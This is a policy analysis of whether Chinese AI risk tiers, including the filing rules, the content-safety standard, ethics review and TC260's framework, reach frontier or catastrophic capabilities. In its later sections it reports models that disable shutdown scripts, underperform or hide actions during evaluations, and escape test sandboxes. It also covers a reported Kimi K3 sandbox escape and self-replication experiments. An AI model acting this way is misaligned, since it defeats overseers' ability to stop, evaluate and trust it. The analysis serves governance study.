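# Whether any Chinese AI risk tier captures frontier or catastrophic capability

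## What a risk tier is and what it would take to capture a dangerous capability

A risk tier, or grade, is a level assigned to a system, an application or an incident, usually so that stricter measures apply at higher levels. Chinese regulators have graded computer networks since the 2000s and data since 2021, and they are now extending the method to artificial intelligence. Chinese policy documents have also begun to name much larger AI dangers: systems that escape human control, copy themselves, or help someone build a biological weapon. Whether these grades relate to those dangers is disputed.

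A risk tier can capture a dangerous capability through a capability trigger, which places a model in a tier because of what it can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way yet. The alternative is application-based grading, which assigns tiers by the setting, task and scale of use. The choice matters most for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far, because such a model may be able to do serious harm before any company has built a product on it.

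The dispute arises because Chinese documents openly discuss catastrophe. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). The AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document from the standards committee TC260, covers both weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), written by a group of mainly Beijing-based researchers, goes further. It defines frontier AI by its capabilities, and it calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its listed contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent,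 though it does not represent the position of any institution or country.

None of this shows that China already regulates catastrophic capability, because a document can name a risk without containing any tier that the risk would trigger. Zhang and colleagues judge that current Chinese measures mainly target harmful content and security problems. They also read the numerical pass marks in one 2025 standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set "capability-based" requirements. That term seems too generous, because the standard covers content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A model could presumably do well on all of those and still be able to explain how to culture a pathogen.

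### Classification and grading

The Chinese name for the method is 分类分级 (classification and grading), which means sorting things by type and then ranking each by seriousness. Article 21 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) applies it to data. The grade depends on the data's importance to the economy and society, and on the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or illegally obtained or used them. Duan, Cai and Hu (2022), writing for the law firm Han Kun, distinguish the two steps. Classification uses stable attributes to give an organisation an orderly inventory of its data. Grading estimates harm to determine how strictly the organisation must protect each item and how far it may share it.

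The method is older in network security. DigiChina's translation of the *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System* (2004) records an early version, and article 23 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) now obliges network operators to follow a ranked protection system with five levels. The National Radio and Television Administration's *Classification guide for classified protection of broadcasting cybersecurity* (2020) shows how an operator arrives at a level. The operator asks whom a failure would hurt and how badly, and reads off the answer:

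| Who or what suffers | Ordinary damage | Serious damage | Especially serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The system that puts a national television channel on air belongs at level 4 because its failure could do especially serious damage to social order and serious damage to national security. The same kind of system at a county station belongs at level 3, and an archive of programmes at level 2. At level 2 and above, the operator must obtain an expert review, approval from the supervising department and a check by the police. If the reach of the service changes enough to alter the likely harm, the operator must grade the system again.

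This approach is awkward to apply to dangerous AI capabilities. A network grade applies to a working system with an identifiable operator, and it reflects what happens when that system breaks or an attacker damages it. A model that can help design a weapon is dangerous when it works perfectly, and it may have no operator if its developer has published the parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Data grading comes closer, because a dataset gets a high grade for what a thief could do with it, even if its owner never uses it. Chinese law therefore has a precedent for grading a thing by its potential for harm, and the method itself doesn't rule out grading models the same way.

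### Which documents bind

How much a tier matters depends on the kind of document that creates it. Chinese texts on AI range from statutes to drafts by professors, and an English summary can easily make them sound alike.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; prevails over everything lower down |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the central government) | Binding; prevails over departmental rules |
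| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" | Ministries and other authorised bodies | Binding, within limits that higher law sets |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | Companies must comply |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The State Council's standardisation authority | Voluntary, but regulators often use it as a benchmark |
| Technical document or practice guide | A standards committee or its secretariat | Guidance |
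| Scholars' draft law | Academics | None |

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out the top of this order. Under article 91, the most important for AI, a departmental rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and without such a basis it may not add to anyone's obligations. A regulator would therefore need one of these to impose new duties on models above some capability threshold. The Cybersecurity Law may provide a weak basis, since its article 20, on AI, commits the state to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision, but it contains no tiers. China also has no general AI law that could set them. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach in which regulators issue separate rules for particular technologies and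 uses.

The main regulator of public-facing AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains that the CAC is one institution with two names, one for the state and one for the Communist Party, and that it formally sits under the Party's Central Committee. This status left some doubt in 2022 about whether its provisions counted as departmental rules. The original Legislation Law let only two categories of State Council agency issue such rules, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the bill that amended the law. Article 91 of the amended law extends this power to "bodies prescribed by law", which probably covers the CAC.

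TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes most of China's AI safety standards. According to SESEC (2024), a European standards liaison office in China, it works under the CAC, the national standards administration and the industry ministry. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also listed as a deputy director of the CAC in SESEC's *Agenda of TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). A TC260 paper may therefore be a fair guide to the regulator's thinking even if it has no legal force. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and instead maintains its influence through TC260's framework.

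Under the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2017), nobody may sell a product or provide a service that fails a mandatory national standard, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones. But China Briefing, a business advisory publication, notes that regulators frequently use recommended standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding law, and that state-owned buyers may write them into tenders. TC260's July 2026 draft on grading AI applications could acquire force in this way. Practice guides rank below both types of standard; the law firm Morrison Foerster classes them as help with implementation, not as binding regulation.

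A draft law that academics publish on their own initiative has no legal force. It is best read as a proposal from people whom lawmakers may later consult, since Article 57 of the Legislation Law allows lawmakers to invite experts to help draft a technical bill or to have a research institution draft it.

### Three questions for any tier

Three questions decide whether a given tier captures a dangerous capability:

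1. Is the thing graded a model or an application?
2. Can capability alone, measured or presumed, move it up a tier?
3. Does the tier carry a duty, and is that duty binding?

A model is the trained system, and an application is a product or service built on it for a particular purpose. One model can underlie thousands of applications, most of them harmless. If only applications are graded, the model's most dangerous ability may never be assessed, because no legitimate application uses it.

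The word "alone" matters in the second question because a grading scheme can count a system's intelligence as one factor alongside its setting and task. A very capable model in a trivial setting may then still get a low grade, depending on how the scheme combines the factors, so the word "capability" in a list of factors is weak evidence that the scheme would grade such a model highly. A capability is "measured" if testers have examined the model for it, and "presumed" if a rule relies on a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training.

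The third question is whether a grade imposes a duty the developer must meet, such as testing the model, reporting to a regulator, tightening security or holding back a release. If it doesn't, the tier labels a danger but does little about it.

### The capabilities at issue

Four dangers recur in the debate. Weapons uplift is the added ability a model gives someone to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. A model that only repeats what textbooks contain provides little uplift. In an autonomous cyberattack, an AI system finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems with little human direction. Self-replication is a system's ability to copy itself onto other machines and keep running there. Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

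Unlike the others, loss of control is an outcome rather than an ability, so nobody can test a model for it directly. Testers can instead look for abilities that would make it possible, such as acquiring money and computing power, evading oversight, or replicating.

The term "loss of control" is also unsettled in Chinese. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that Chinese literature contained no definition of it for AI. Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the paper, proposes that control is lost when either the system fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it. The second condition matches ordinary English usage, but the first is so wide that an ordinary malfunction could satisfy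 it.

Li also counts the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which the TC260 framework describes, as loss of control. Zhang and colleagues treat that as a separate danger, in which a malicious person gets help from a model that is still under control. They use "loss of control" for an AI that evades its creators, acquires resources and replicates itself. A Chinese text that mentions 失控 (loss of control) may therefore be referring to a rogue system, a terrorist using a chatbot or a robot that has veered off course, and a threshold would need to specify which. Li suggests borrowing from international law, where "overall control" of an armed group means organising, coordinating or planning its military actions and "effective control" requires direct orders for specific acts. Neither test includes a measurement that an evaluator could run on a model.

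### What a capability trigger looks like elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of grading. Its "high-risk" class depends on where people deploy a system, much like application-based grading in China. A separate class, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", depends on the model's size and capability. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), as the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions explains. This threshold is a crude proxy for ability and doesn't measure skill in biology or hacking in particular. But a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model is finished, and nobody has to agree on how to test for danger.

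The Act grades the model, a presumption about capability is enough to move it up a tier, and the higher tier carries binding duties. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers who use it must define tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

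The EU has been amending the Act, but this part survives. Negotiators agreed on the changes on May 6, 2026, and formal adoption is expected over the summer, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk uses, the half of the Act that most resembles Chinese grading. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* found that the original proposal left the Act's risk-based structure alone. The obligations on the largest models already apply.

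AI developers' own safety frameworks use a more direct trigger. The developer announces how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, which results would cross a threshold, and what it will do at each threshold. It then runs the tests at set intervals. For instance, a developer might commit to adding stronger safeguards before releasing any model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. These tests measure the ability itself, whereas the EU presumption relies on computation as a proxy. The weakness is that the developer both sets the thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

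These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but American states have started to require them by law. California's SB 53, which Zhang and colleagues describe, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Both laws let developers set their own thresholds. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require such frameworks, along with tests for catastrophic risk, by extending the assessments its regulators already demand before a public AI service can launch.

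## Rules in force: filing, security assessment and ethics review

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, cover algorithms that rank, recommend or generate online content. Article 23 requires the agencies to set up a "graded and categorized" system for managing companies that offer services using these algorithms. Grades are to depend on whether a service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capability", what kind of content it carries, how many people use it, how important its data are, and how much it interferes with users' activities.

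These criteria describe a service and its audience. The provisions don't define "social mobilization capability", but because it is listed with the number of users, it seems to mean a service's power to get people to act together rather than a capability an evaluator could test a model for. A popular but mediocre chatbot would presumably score high on several of the criteria, while a much more capable model that a laboratory shares with a dozen partners would score low on most of them. Article 23 also doesn't specify the number of grades, the cut-offs between them or the duties attached to each.

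### The filing duty

The binding rules use a simpler yes-or-no test. Under article 24 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's provisions, a provider whose service has public opinion properties or social mobilization capability must complete a filing (备案), a form of registration, within ten working days of starting the service. Article 27 adds a security assessment. If a provider fails to file and refuses to correct this, regulators can suspend updates to the service and fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large developer.

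Filing isn't formally a licence. Article 25 requires the CAC to accept complete paperwork within 30 working days, so it has no formal ground for rejecting a model as too capable. Officials could still use the process to hold back a strong model, but they would be exercising discretion rather than applying a risk tier.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applied the same trigger to generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization. Articles 3 and 16 again call for graded supervision, and direct government departments to write rules or guidelines "by type and grade" that suit both the technology's characteristics and its uses in particular industries. The reference to the technology's characteristics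 would allow a grade based on capability. But no binding set of grades has followed so far, and the nearest attempt, TC260's July 2026 draft, grades applications.

For frontier models, the more important provision is probably the exemption in article 2. The measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a model with dangerous abilities and use it internally without incurring any duty under the measures. Selling public access through a programming interface counts as providing a service, but publishing a model's parameters for others to run is different. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, summarises an article in *Science* by Chinese legal and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two model AI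 laws. The experts describe Chinese regulation as exempting both research and the open-sourcing of models, which they say helps innovation. They also acknowledge that misuse of open models could pose "extreme risks", and suggest more caution with frontier models.

### What a developer submits and what the tests measure

Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), providers were to carry out the security assessment themselves, against the document's requirements, and submit the report when they filed. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned that document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025 and supports the same filing work. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard. The pass marks that Zhang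 and colleagues discuss come from it.

Together the two documents describe roughly this process:

1. The developer cleans the training data. It samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, of which 96% must be clean, and at least a tenth of the data by software, where the pass mark is 98%.
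2. The developer builds its test materials. These include a list of at least 10,000 keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every listed risk, and two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system and history, so that a model can't pass by dodging every sensitive subject.
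3. Assessors test the model. They judge its answers to at least 1,000 questions by hand and do the same again with software, and each time at least 90% of the answers must be free of all the listed risks. They then draw at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.
4. The provider submits the assessment report with its filing. For the algorithm filing it also gives the form of the service, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment.
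5. After an important update to the model, the provider carries out the safety assessment again in-house.

Everything therefore depends on which risks are on the list. There are 31, in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
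| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure |

The list omits weapons uplift, loss of control, self-replication and autonomous cyberattack. Some entries, especially those on national security and on content that other laws prohibit, are broad enough for a tester to include a question about weapons. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard also requires models to refuse "obviously extreme" questions, but no one is required to ask about nerve agents. "Promotion of terrorism" is not a good substitute for an entry on weapons, because an accurate laboratory protocol for growing a pathogen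 does not promote terrorism.

Adding weapons to the list would not solve the problem, because a model can pass while still giving some unsafe answers. Suppose TC260 made weapons uplift the 32nd risk and gave it 20 test questions, the minimum for most of the lower-priority entries. A model could answer all 20 in full and still pass, since they would make up at most 2% of a sample of 1,000 and the standard tolerates 10%. That tolerance may be reasonable for rude or biased answers, where the harm depends on how often they occur, but a single good answer about weapons might be enough to cause serious harm.

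The Chinese test measures how often a model misbehaves when an assessor questions it, and a model that refuses does well. A test for dangerous capability is meant to find the most a model could do for a skilled and persistent user, which may require first removing its tendency to refuse. This difference matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to train the refusals away.

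The standard does test models, even though it is services that have to file. Its 90% mark applies to a model's raw output, before the provider's filters. China therefore already has a routine in which developers test a model against numerical marks and report the results to a regulator. Every model faces the same marks regardless of its ability, and passing them does not place it in a grade. The standard calls for stronger protection only in certain settings, such as critical infrastructure, public security, medical information and psychological counselling, which is a limited form of grading by application.

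In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past the sandbox in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). None of the standard's 31 risks covers that behaviour. The standard may also have less effect on the risks it does cover than readers would expect from its numbers. The American editors who published the English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release models and how hard they compete.

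### The warning that dropped out of the standard

TC260-003 did mention catastrophic dangers. Under its general provisions, providers were to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that might be able to deceive people or to replicate or modify themselves. Providers were also to focus on the misuse of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 published the document in February 2024, seven months before the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

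The passage required little in practice. The assessment that providers had to submit covered only the 31 risks, so they did not have to test for deception or self-replication or report any results. The passage also set no tier or extra duty for models with these abilities.

But the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the draft national standard of May 2024, dropped the warning when it replaced the old general provisions with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final standard has no overview, and nothing in its requirements replaces the warning. A clause in TC260-003 about third-party foundation models disappeared at the same time. It had required anyone building on such a model to choose one that its developer had filed, which at least extended the filing duty to the underlying model.

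The text lost its only passage on catastrophic danger when it went from a technical document to a national standard, and neither version explains the cut. One plausible reason is that a national standard needs requirements an assessor can check, and nobody can check whether a company has paid close attention. Tests for self-replication were also immature at the time. Shanghai AI Lab, which had helped to draft TC260-003, published one only later in 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the researchers gave AI agents a plausible reason to copy themselves, such as a surge in demand or a cut in their computing resources, and tracked each agent from forming the intention to checking that the copy had worked. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Another possible reason for the cut is that officials moved the subject to the AI Safety Governance Framework.

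### Ethics review

A separate system covers research and development, so it applies even to models that haven't been released to the public. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) require organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people. Seven kinds of work need the approval of an outside panel as well as the committee's approval. A government department convenes the panel, which must include at least five leading experts in the field as well as specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, and two-thirds of the panel must approve.

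Four of the seven are biological or medical, such as creating new species and altering human germ cells. The other three concern AI in some form. A dedicated set of rules for AI now repeats those three. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* appeared as a draft in August 2025, and ten government bodies issued the final version in April 2026, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), expert re-examination applies to the development of:

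- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health;
- algorithm models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous automated decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or personal health.

The last of these looks closest to the concerns about frontier AI. Its Chinese wording is 具有高度自主能力, literally "having a high degree of autonomous ability", and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) repeats it in its official explanation. Autonomy is a property of the system, and the duty applies while the system is still in development. But the entry also requires that the system be for (面向) a setting with safety or health risks. Software that runs a chemical plant would clearly qualify. A general-purpose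 agent that can work alone for days and break into computer networks might not, because its developer built it for no setting in particular. The wording seems to point to intended use, though a ministry could argue that such an agent is dangerous in any setting. The measures also neither define "highly autonomous" nor provide a way to measure it.

The entry on public opinion has no such second condition, so the ability to exert political and social influence is sufficient by itself. The entry covers algorithm models as well as applications, and it applies during development. Read literally, it is a binding capability trigger. The ability overlaps with "harmful manipulation" in the EU's Code of Practice, but it is far from weapons or loss of control. The entry also sets no threshold or test, so a committee must presumably judge from the developer's description whether a model is influential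 enough.

Article 26 weakens the list considerably. If an AI activity already falls under filing, registration or approval rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules take ethics into account, the developer may skip the review by outside experts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presents this as reducing the burden on companies. The models with the most influence on public opinion are likely to be those behind popular chatbots, which go through filing, so the content tests described above could replace an independent review for them. The measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs says in its commentary that companies must now do so.

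The ethics rules form a system of tiers, although the ministries don't use that word. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* calls it a "risk-based approach". If the risk is no greater than in daily life, two committee members can review the project. Otherwise, at least five members meet and normally decide within 30 days. They then check on the project at least once a year. Listed projects also need review by the outside panel and a check every six months. A committee can suspend or end a project if its risks change.

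An unlisted frontier model could still face the ordinary level of review, because the rules cover any AI development that may threaten life and health or public order. Under article 15, the committee must consider whether users can control, guide and intervene in the basic operation of the system, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies. These criteria come closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the filing regime, but the committee usually belongs to the developer and has no set tests to run. Officials also seem to have been thinking of other dangers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of ethical risk, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions discrimination and emotional dependence.

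Enforcement is at an early stage. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2023 rules allow penalties for anyone who starts a listed project without expert approval. Neither those rules nor the 2026 measures set fines, and both rely on other laws for the amounts. In May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot programme to work out how ethics review should operate, starting in the provinces that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua.

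### The Cybersecurity Law and the guidelines on agents

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the highest-ranking text in this group and the least specific about AI. Its article 20 contains no tiers. It promises state support for AI research, data and computing power, better ethics rules, and closer supervision of risk. AI Safety in China notes that lawmakers put the article in a chapter on support and promotion, which sets out what the state will do, and judges the article to be mainly a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers.

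The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, bring loss of control closer to everyday products. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and provide that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" (an agent going wrong while it runs) as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities.

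Like 失控 elsewhere, the phrase is ambiguous and could mean a malfunction or a rogue system. The newspaper's account describes duties for agents in general and mentions no tier, so a simple booking assistant and an agent capable of serious hacking would apparently face the same requirements. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework also has an appendix on agents, but the framework is only guidance.

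### The three questions

| Instrument | Model or application? | Can capability alone raise the tier? | What duty follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing rules of 2022 and 2023 | Services open to the public | No; the trigger is influence on public opinion or social mobilization | Filing and security assessment; binding |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | The raw output of the model behind a service | No tiers; every model faces the same pass marks | Content tests; voluntary in form, but part of filing in practice |
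| Ethics review list | Models, applications and systems in development | Yes for influence on public opinion; for high autonomy, only in a risky setting | Outside expert review; binding, but filed services may skip it |
| Cybersecurity Law, article 20 | Neither | No tiers | None for developers |
| Agent guidelines of 2026 | AI agents | No tier reported | Detecting and blocking improper behaviour; guidelines |

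The ethics list would be the easiest of these to extend to catastrophic capability. It already covers models in development, and the ministries may adjust it as needed without a new law. An entry for models that can give substantial help with biological weapons would take one sentence, although someone would then have to decide how to test for that capability. The ministries would also have to narrow article 26, which would otherwise let developers of the most widely used models avoid the new review by filing. They could have made both changes when they wrote the AI-specific measures, but they carried over the three AI entries from 2023 almost word for word.

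## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to version 3.0

In May 2024 the content-safety standard lost its warning about self-replicating systems and weapons. Four months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and suggested countermeasures, covered both dangers in more detail. TC260 has issued a new version every September since, under the CAC's guidance. The framework describes catastrophic dangers far more fully than the binding rules do. Since 2025 it has also included a scale for grading AI risk, but it is unclear whether a dangerous model would rank high on it.

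### Version 1.0 and its missing threshold

Version 1.0 deals with weapons under the heading of dual-use technology. TC260 described weapons uplift without using the term, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same passage covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Loss of control comes later, under ethical risks, where TC260 said future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

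Both passages are listed under "application" risks, which TC260 separated from "inherent" flaws such as bias and unexplainable output. Self-replication fits poorly there, since nobody deploys a system so that it can escape human control. Version 1.0 also uses "loss of control" in its milder sense, for AI in finance, energy or transport that fails because of misuse or an outside attack.

To address weapons risks, TC260 proposed that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training sets. It also proposed that providers remove features people might abuse and get better at tracing what their systems end up doing. It proposed almost nothing for loss of control. Its measures for ethical risks are to filter out discrimination and to equip systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, with emergency controls. Neither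 measure would cover a self-replicating model in a private research laboratory.

But one clause in the part on governance goes further than any rule now in force. In it, TC260 recommended registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in specific industries and sectors. Either condition would be enough, so the first is a capability trigger. A powerful enough system would have to register even if no one had put it to a sensitive use. Registered systems would also need safety protection throughout their life, from design to maintenance.

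The clause gives no figure for either capacity and no test for reasoning. "Computing capacity" could mean the computation used to train a model, as in the EU's presumption, or the hardware the system runs on. The same paragraph also calls for grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, the idea TC260 went on to develop.

### Version 2.0 and the arrival of grades

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the new version. The passage on weapons is longer than in version 1.0 and has a new title, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

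*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the reasoning. Developers train models on broad datasets that may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems can also look up documents while answering. Without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn about such weapons, and even make and use them.

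In this explanation, the danger comes from what the model knows, but the technical countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote is to exclude sensitive data from training, not to test the model's knowledge. That countermeasure was already in version 1.0. Filtering may well help, but a developer can filter its data without finding out whether the finished model can still help someone make a weapon, perhaps by reasoning from ordinary biology and chemistry.

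The warning about rogue AI also became more specific. According to Jiang, TC260 now could not rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what anyone expected, after which a system might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. The drafters added a governing principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, which calls for humans to make the final decision at critical stages. Suggested countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

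Chinese commentators took these additions seriously. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the move a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Sheehan and Singer note that Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the update had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, which makes the praise unsurprising but suggests that the regulator wanted readers to notice the change. However, neither the human-control principle nor the circuit breaker depends on a grade. As described, both would apply to weak and strong systems alike.

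SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that version 1.0 introduced only the concept of grading AI systems, while version 2.0 grades AI risks using three factors and five levels. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention a registration threshold for computing or reasoning capacity when they describe this grading system. The filing rules haven't adopted such a threshold.

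In version 2.0, TC260 also added the framework's most explicit reference to catastrophe, a call for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks. The corresponding paragraph of version 1.0 contains no such call. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quoted the phrase ten months before version 3.0 came out.

### What version 3.0 adds

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) was published on September 14, 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, several expert bodies, research institutes and companies worked on it, including the CAC's data and technology centre. Version 3.0 keeps the basic structure of classifying risks, pairing them with technical responses and adding broader governance measures, but the list of risks changed much more.

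In the preface, TC260 warns that models already show a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which they learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of this progress will go beyond what humans can predict and control, and says this needs attention and vigilance. Such self-improvement is a clear case for a capability trigger, because it could happen entirely inside a developer's laboratory, with no users and no product.

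In the risk list itself, the most striking addition is an entry on models whose behaviour departs from expectations. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry gives examples from industry reports:

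- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Others exploited flaws in a test environment to break out of isolation and intrude into real external systems, in order to raise their test scores.

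TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control and interrupt a model and harder to trust safety evaluations.

Autonomous cyberattack has its own entry, separate from the older concern that criminals will use AI to attack networks. In the new scenario, an agent pursuing a legitimate goal forms the intention to attack without any prompting and carries out the attack by itself. TC260 thinks a severe case could cause a large cybersecurity incident with no warning. The accompanying box explains how this could happen. Models have become better at reasoning about code and planning over long periods, and operators give agents access to networks, programs and files. If the constraints on the model, the sandbox and the monitoring are too weak, mistaken reasoning can lead directly to real operations. Advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations on their own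 and escaped the limits of their test environments.

These passages stand in different parts of the document, and only the last row of the table concerns grading:

| Matter | Place in version 3.0 | New since version 2.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-accelerating improvement | Preface | Yes |
| Deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities | Risk list, among inherent risks of models | Yes |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Risk list, among application risks | Yes |
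| Norms for catastrophic risk | Opening statement of principles | No |
| Application scenario, level of intelligence, scale | Principle on agile governance, with an appendix on grading | No |

The risk list has clearly moved towards frontier capabilities. In 2024 TC260 treated AI acquiring resources for itself as a future possibility and listed it under the ethics of applications. By 2026 it described unauthorised acquisition of resources as something models may do now, and classed it as a flaw in the model. This matters here because TC260 thereby accepts that a model can be dangerous before anyone builds a product on it. Escape from human control in the fullest sense remains in a third class, "derivative" risks, which version 2.0 introduced for the wider effects of AI on society.

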